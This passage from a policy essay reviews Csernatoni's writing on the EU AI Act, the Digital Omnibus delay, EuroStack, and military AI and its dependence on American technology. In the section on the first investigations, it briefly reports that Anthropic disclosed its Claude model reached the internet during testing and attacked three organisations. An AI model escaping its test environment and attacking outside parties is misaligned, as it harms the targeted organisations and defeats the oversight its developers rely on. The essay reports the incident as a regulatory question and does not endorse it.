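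Critics of the directive feared that it would clash with existing liability laws and add to compliance costs. That was a fair reason to redraft it, but it gave little reason to expect that dropping it would make Europe more competitive, since the directive had never applied and so had cost companies little. Draghi's proposals strengthen the case for a liability law, because he wants regulators to judge models afterwards by the risks they have demonstrated. The less regulators do beforehand, the more victims need a workable way to claim compensation.

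### Public money, EuroStack and the price of sovereignty

Csernatoni's first recommendation is much more public investment, designed to attract private venture capital so that promising start-ups don't move away or sell to foreign buyers. The EU and its member states were already putting €2.1 billion into the first AI factories, supercomputing centres meant mainly for start-ups and smaller firms. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €50 billion initiative for AI. By comparison, Stargate, a private American venture led by companies including OpenAI, had promised $500 billion.

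Csernatoni attributes America's lead to state-backed investment rather than looser rules, but Stargate fits this explanation badly. She is right that the US government paid for much of the early work behind the internet and GPS. For projects like Stargate, however, she reports that it avoids direct public funding and instead helps with cheap energy and eases land permits, which is a form of deregulation.

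She also supports EuroStack, a plan for European-controlled technology at every layer from chips to cloud services and software. Nearly a hundred industry leaders, including some from Airbus and the cloud company OVHcloud, backed it in an open letter in March 2025. She cites the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which proposed an initial fund of €10 billion and estimated that complete independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, some of it private money. The €300 billion estimate looks too low, because private investors put nearly as much into American AI in 2025 alone, and EuroStack would have to cover much more than AI.

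Even at that price, independence might not make Europe richer. Meyers (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, points out that businesses become less competitive if they have to use weaker or more expensive European products. He would rather Europe create technologies that the rest of the world can't do without. Encompass' *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?* argues that because technology companies specialise, Europe is unlikely to have competitive products at every layer, and a complete European stack would probably need protection from foreign rivals.

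The counterargument is that dependence on American technology can also do harm. Csernatoni warned in 2025 that Washington might use it as leverage. A year later, the American export-control order cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models. European cloud services would not have solved that problem, because customers had lost access to the models themselves. They would have needed a European model of similar quality, and Draghi counted only three large foundation models from the EU in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States.

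A narrower plan therefore makes more sense than full independence. *Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes building "just enough" capacity in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape the most dangerous dependencies. The Commission has also chosen a limited approach. Its Technological Sovereignty Package, presented on 3 June 2026 (Hullin 2026, *Building Europe's technological sovereignty*), includes a law on cloud computing and AI that would reserve the most sensitive public cloud contracts for European providers. Meyers thinks these contracts are too few to transform the industry. He also expects large American companies to cope with many of the other requirements more easily than small European ones, and fears that governments will favour firms from their own countries.

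Csernatoni had described that last problem in her chapter of *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (2024), a Carnegie Europe volume that Ülgen co-edited. In *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (2025), where she and Ülgen discuss the chapter, she explains that France and Germany support joint projects in principle but protect their own companies, while smaller countries fear that a single plan would favour the big ones. Some eastern members prefer to stay close to American standards because they rely on the United States for security. She says little in her paper on the AI Act, published two weeks before that discussion, about how EuroStack would overcome these divisions. The divisions persist, and Dempsey (2026), in *Starlink Should Make Europe Act Strategically*, still cites national interests, too many EU institutions and too little political will as obstacles.

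### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

Pouget and Zuhdi ask whether companies can follow the EU's rules, rather than whether the EU should keep them, which is Csernatoni's question. In established industries, a manufacturer rates each hazard by its severity and likelihood, then decides which risks to reduce. This works well enough for physical injuries. But the AI Act also covers fundamental rights, and the EU's charter lists fifty of them. There is no agreed scale for how severe a breach of privacy is, and the standards bodies feel they lack both the expertise and the authority to set one.

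Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set thresholds for when unequal results need investigation. It could decide, for instance, that a system for evaluating workers needs investigation if scores consistently differ by 20 percent between men and women, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care. Officials would then have to say openly how much unequal treatment they will tolerate, which is uncomfortable, but otherwise each company decides for itself.

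AI systems are also hard to test. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece, but with a system that has learned from data they have to test its behaviour, and it may still fail in a situation that nobody tried. The Commission's specifications for HIV tests set out how many experiments to run and what score a test must reach. By contrast, when the Commission's research centre examined eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. General-purpose models are harder still to test, because nobody can list all their uses in advance, and a company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. Pouget and Zuhdi want developers to pass on more information, and regulators to hire people who can judge a system where the standards are vague.

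They noted that a standard usually takes about three years to write. The first high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and in October 2025 EAIF (2025), an industry group, thought the standards were unlikely to be ready well before then. The following month the Commission proposed a delay. According to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), many companies welcomed the extra time, but others worried about how the delay would affect getting clear, final standards.

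The proposal became the Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk systems must now comply by 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2028 if they are built into products that already have their own safety rules. Those built-in systems had been due to comply in August 2027. The amendment also added a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of people. The Commission had proposed changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity law at the same time, but Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, reported that these were still under negotiation in mid-June.

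Csernatoni's account of deregulation only partly fits the delay to the high-risk rules. The EU was responding to pressure over competitiveness, but it also had a practical reason to wait, because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. Postponing a rule is also milder than repealing it. Still, the people the rules protect have to wait another 12 to 16 months, depending on the system, and if the standards are late again, companies will have a precedent for requesting another delay. Her main objection also holds. The delay may save companies some money and trouble, but it does nothing about Europe's small venture capital market or its reliance on American cloud services.

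She is less convincing about the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to other countries. She warned that deregulation might erode it, but a year earlier she had doubted that European rules could become the world's standard, so it is unclear how much influence the EU had to lose. In the interview with Ülgen she was less worried, and accepted that "a dose of pragmatism" could make the Act less divisive if the EU did not weaken it too much.

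### The first investigations

The EU did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to investigate their developers, including the largest American ones. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Within days of gaining these powers, the EU gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. Csernatoni raised the possibility in 2025 that Brussels was capitulating to the United States, but its new powers over American developers count against this.

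Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic, which had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

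These cases matter more to Csernatoni's argument than a delayed standard for recruitment software. In 2025 she warned that without strong rules, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) could worsen existential risks. A year earlier she had mostly treated such risks as a narrative to question.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers dispute the Commission's authority because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act applies to a model on sale but not to a stronger one that its developer is still testing, even when that model attacks a company in Europe.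 The EU would have to amend the Act again to close that gap, this time making it stricter.

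## Defence technology and military AI

The EU helps pay for military AI, although its AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. In *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, Csernatoni (2026) argues that the EU is funding this technology without having decided what it is for. The short essay brings together arguments she has been making since 2021 about money, law and dependence on the United States.

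### New defence and its missing purpose

The European Commission calls its approach "new defence". It wants equipment that is cheap, quick to develop and easy to adapt, with software providing much of the performance. If an enemy learns to jam a drone, for example, the manufacturer should be able to change the software within weeks. The Commission has drawn this lesson largely from Ukraine, and it expects start-ups and smaller firms to do much of the work.

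The EU's flagship defence projects cover drones, the eastern border, missiles and satellites. Csernatoni accepts that Europe needs such equipment, but she criticises the EU for not explaining which conflicts it is preparing for, what military effects it wants, or what political limits it would keep. She calls a shield "a posture, not a strategy", because it may help Europe absorb an attack without giving it a plan for taking the initiative.

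The charge is a little harsh, since projects for the eastern border are plainly designed with Russia in mind. But the missing answers affect what Europe should buy. Thousands of cheap drones would suit a long land war in the Baltic states but do much less to protect undersea cables. Csernatoni doesn't say which conflict she would prioritise either.

Five years earlier, Csernatoni was more worried about the amount of funding. *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (Csernatoni, 2021) examined the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. Its proposed budget for 2021–2027 was cut from €13 billion to about €8 billion, partly because some governments expected to pay in more than they got out. The Commission set aside up to 8 percent for disruptive technologies, or at most €640 million, about €90 million a year. A single Pentagon contract with Anthropic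 was later worth $200 million. Csernatoni doubted that the fund could support much risky innovation. By 2026, she described the EU's funding as rapid and focused instead on what the EU was buying.

One reason nobody has had to answer that question may be that the EU presents this spending as industrial policy. Lingevicius argues in *Tracing Military AI in the EU* that the EU treats AI as a civilian market matter and sidelines the military side, even while it builds military power through programmes such as the fund. Officials can defend an industrial programme by pointing to the companies it helps, without describing a war.

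### Strategic conversion

Csernatoni's remedy is "strategic conversion", the capacity to move innovation responsibly between civilian and military use. Armed forces would turn commercial breakthroughs into usable equipment, and advances made for defence would spread to the wider economy.

A defence company could retrain a civilian AI model to help an army find targets. For example, a car insurer might use a model to pick out the place, time and vehicles in each accident claim, compare them with photographs and rank the claims by how much they need an inspector. After retraining on military material, the same model could look for artillery positions in intercepted messages, drone images and scouts' reports, and rank the possible positions for a targeting officer.

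Most of the technology for ranking insurance claims carries over to ranking targets, but a mistake that would have wasted an inspector's afternoon may now lead the army to shell a farm. The enemy will also plant decoys and false messages. So the company has to test the model again under those conditions, and the army has to decide what the officer must check before anyone fires. If the company then improves the model's ability to spot forged evidence, the insurer can use the improvement against fraud. But the insurer's customers supplied their addresses and photographs to settle a claim, and a responsible conversion would not pass those on to the army.

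The idea predates the term. In 2021 Csernatoni described a Commission plan for "synergies" between the civil, defence and space industries, a word she counted 31 times in 17 pages. The plan already aimed to bring civilian inventions into defence and military inventions into civilian use. In 2026 she added a demand for limits, which is the least developed part of the essay. She writes that Europe should not turn every start-up, laboratory and data space into a defence asset, but she offers no test for deciding which ones it may use.

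Meanwhile, companies have started converting without a strategy. In her 2025 paper on the AI Act, Csernatoni gave the example of Helsing, a German company whose software helps guide drone targeting in Ukraine. It has partnered with the French start-up Mistral to combine language models with decision-making in combat. Europe therefore already has some capacity for conversion, but has made no public decision about how far to take it.

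### Rules for dual-use AI

Governments justify the AI Act's military exemption by their right to protect national security. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) argues that national control alone is no longer enough, because military AI has effects across borders and the European Defence Fund shows that EU governments can already cooperate on defence.

Her first reason is the better one, because if one country exports a targeting system with poor safeguards, people elsewhere bear the consequences. The fund is weaker evidence than she suggests, since a government can share the cost of research and still refuse to let anyone else decide how its army uses the results. She concedes in the same article that security and defence are not EU competences.

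She proposed that the EU adapt the AI Act's risk tiers to military and dual-use systems and seek a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Under the more detailed proposal in her 2025 paper, EU countries would use the same criteria to classify AI with possible military uses, and the riskier systems would need a licence. Export rules would be uniform and include checks on how a foreign buyer intends to use a system.

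Under this scheme, the insurer's model might need no licence as an office tool. The retrained version would move to a higher tier, and the company would need permission to sell it abroad. This would close a gap in the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Lingevicius warning that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, even as the line between civilian and military AI blurs.

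Licensing would work best on complete products such as drones and targeting software, and would do little to control a model that anyone can download and retrain. Csernatoni herself doubted in 2024 that nuclear treaties could serve as a template, because AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons.

International rules are no further along. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted a summit on responsible military AI, the United States issued a political declaration, and UN members passed a resolution on autonomous weapons. She judged all three too limited to support a comprehensive global regime. She still found international efforts either lagging or unenforceable in April 2026, the year by which the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty.

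### Human judgement at machine speed

A law that requires human control may achieve little if the person exercising it has no time to think. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that commanders used to have too little information and now receive more than they can evaluate, as scores and target lists that look more certain than they are.

Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men on how likely they were to be militants. Analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, mostly confirming that the target was male. In under two weeks, a related system, Gospel, recommended 200 attacks on buildings and other infrastructure, about a hundred times the pace of human officers, who might have produced 50 recommendations in a year. She compares the person who approves such a strike to a signature on a document,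 which is legally traceable but irrelevant to the document's contents.

She also sees benefits in military AI. It has increased the rate at which Ukrainian drones engage their targets, and it coordinates Israeli and American air defences so that they don't waste interceptors on the same missile. The American LUCAS drone, first used in combat against Iran in 2026, recognises objects by sight instead of flying to fixed coordinates. She writes that this makes it more precise and less dangerous to civilians than the Iranian drone that American engineers copied to build it.

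She wants European armies to protect a "deliberative pause", the time a person needs to evaluate a recommendation and overrule it. She asks only that some targeting stay slow, because a pause isn't always possible. An incoming ballistic missile leaves almost no time for deliberation, but a decision about a list of suspected militants can usually wait an hour.

The pause also slows targeting. If the army's converted insurance model produces a list of 300 positions a day, an officer can check them in an hour and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 50 hours, so the army needs several more officers or has to give up most of the targets. Csernatoni calls the pause a strategic asset, but her case for it is mainly legal and moral, and she doesn't show that an army that pauses will fight better. The legal and moral case is strong enough for target lists like Lavender's,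 where a 20-second check could hardly catch a mistake.

She thinks Europe can lead on these rules because the United States has stopped trying. In February 2026, the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract within hours. They conclude that Europeans who use American models can't rely on the developer's safeguards and need their own controls.

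An American retreat does not make Europe a leader, because the EU has little authority over how its members' armies fight. Csernatoni wrote the April article for EU Cyber Direct, the Commission-funded project that promotes European policy abroad, and the Commission would have welcomed her suggestion that Europe may be "uniquely positioned" to lead. But she also warned the EU against simply copying the American pursuit of speed.

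### Starlink and the Anthropic order

In the June essay, Csernatoni calls dependence the harder issue and writes that "by some estimates" the EU imports around 80 percent of its digital infrastructure. On Carnegie Europe's website, the figure links to a Commission page about how the Commission's own digital tools could help EuroStack. The source is weak because the page promotes a remedy for the dependence it describes. Csernatoni also doesn't define digital infrastructure or specify whether the 80 percent refers to spending, equipment or use. Two recent cases are better evidence of this dependence.

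The first is Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces suddenly lost service on terminals moving faster than 160 kilometres an hour, such as those on drones and helicopters. Von Thun (2026), in *Musk's Starlink Sabotage Exposes Europe's Kill Switch Vulnerabilities*, reports that units had to cancel missions and that the cut crippled defences against Russia's jet-powered drones. By mid-November it had happened again. Dempsey holds Musk responsible, while Ukrainian officials told reporters that Donald Trump was pressing Volodymyr Zelensky to make concessions in peace talks. Musk and the US government denied responsibility.

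Csernatoni had warned in May 2025 that Washington might one day disable weapons its European allies relied on, citing an earlier American threat to use Starlink against Ukraine. That has not happened to an EU country, but Dempsey asks what would happen if someone restricted Starlink while a NATO member was under attack.

The second case is the June 2026 export-control order on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which applied even to the company's foreign employees. Csernatoni published her essay while the models were still switched off. Unlike the Starlink restriction, this was an open government order, and it wasn't aimed at any one country, so Europe can lose access without being the target of a dispute.

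Dependence on foreign AI models and dependence on foreign satellites need different remedies. An army can run a model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. A somewhat weaker model would probably be good enough for sorting reports, but it might not be for cyber defence, because an attacker with a better model could find the flaws first. Satellites are harder to replace, since a backup network has to be in orbit before a crisis starts.

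Csernatoni rejects complete self-sufficiency as unaffordable and undesirable. She wants the EU's security strategy to identify where it needs its own computing power for defence, where sensitive work requires European models, where it must have guaranteed access to satellites, and where trusted partners are good enough. She calls the aim leverage, but she describes resilience, the ability to keep operating when a supplier withdraws. Leverage would require the United States to depend on Europe for something, which is closer to what Meyers proposed for European technology.

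Her list is sensible, but Europe lacks the information to fill it in. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that Europe has no count of the military channels that run through American commercial satellites, and no figure for the cost of replacing them. It recommends that the Commission publish yearly tests of how well these links would hold up. That would be a good first step, because governments need to know what their dependencies are before they can decide which to accept.

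### Objections and the new security strategy

Many governments object that the choice of military capabilities belongs to them and to NATO, and that the Commission is using defence to extend its powers. Csernatoni replies that the EU should play a supporting role, shaping the industry, technology, rules and infrastructure that European defence needs. This division of labour is reasonable but hard to reconcile with her main complaint. If national governments and NATO decide which wars to prepare for, the EU can't be expected to answer that question by itself.

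Others ask why the EU needs another strategy when it could carry out the ones it has. Pierre Vimont, writing in Carnegie Europe's *European Security Strategy* (2026), notes that the previous strategy, the Strategic Compass, was only four years old. Csernatoni answers that without a clearer idea of its purpose, Europe may develop disruptive weapons before deciding what kind of power it wants to be.

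Dempsey's examples support the sceptics. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, was first proposed in 1981, and its first part began working only in 2011, after long quarrels over which country's companies would build what. France and Germany abandoned a €100 billion fighter jet after Dassault and Airbus fought over leadership, costs and how to divide the work. Both projects had a clear purpose but suffered from national rivalry, which a better strategy document would not have removed. Europe may also face American pressure if it builds alternatives. The US ambassador to the EU has threatened "devastating" retaliation if the EU favours European companies when it renews the arrangements for satellite-to-phone internet.

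A third worry, which Csernatoni shares, is that military money will take over civilian research. She responds that conversion must be "bounded and accountable". The licensing scheme in her 2025 paper could set some of those bounds, but it covers finished systems and their buyers, not whether a university should accept defence funding or a hospital should share its data.

The Commission had planned to finish the new security strategy in time for von der Leyen's State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, but missed that date. In the speech, she promised to propose one. She also backed a new system for coordinating responses to hybrid attacks and a European Security Council that would include Britain, Norway, Ukraine and Canada, according to The Straits Times' *EU's von der Leyen backs European Security Council and 'playbook' against sabotage* (2026). These proposals might help leaders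 decide faster in a crisis, but they don't settle how far civilian technology should serve the military, which American systems Europe must replace, or which decisions a person must still make.

The strategy will also have to satisfy governments that want less from it than Csernatoni does. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, hoped it would not propose structures separate from NATO, as Venckūnas reports in *Prezidentas tikisi, kad naujoji ES saugumo strategija nesiūlys atskirų nuo NATO struktūrų*. Governments on Russia's border have good reason to protect the alliance they rely on, but much of Europe's dependence on American technology also comes from that alliance.
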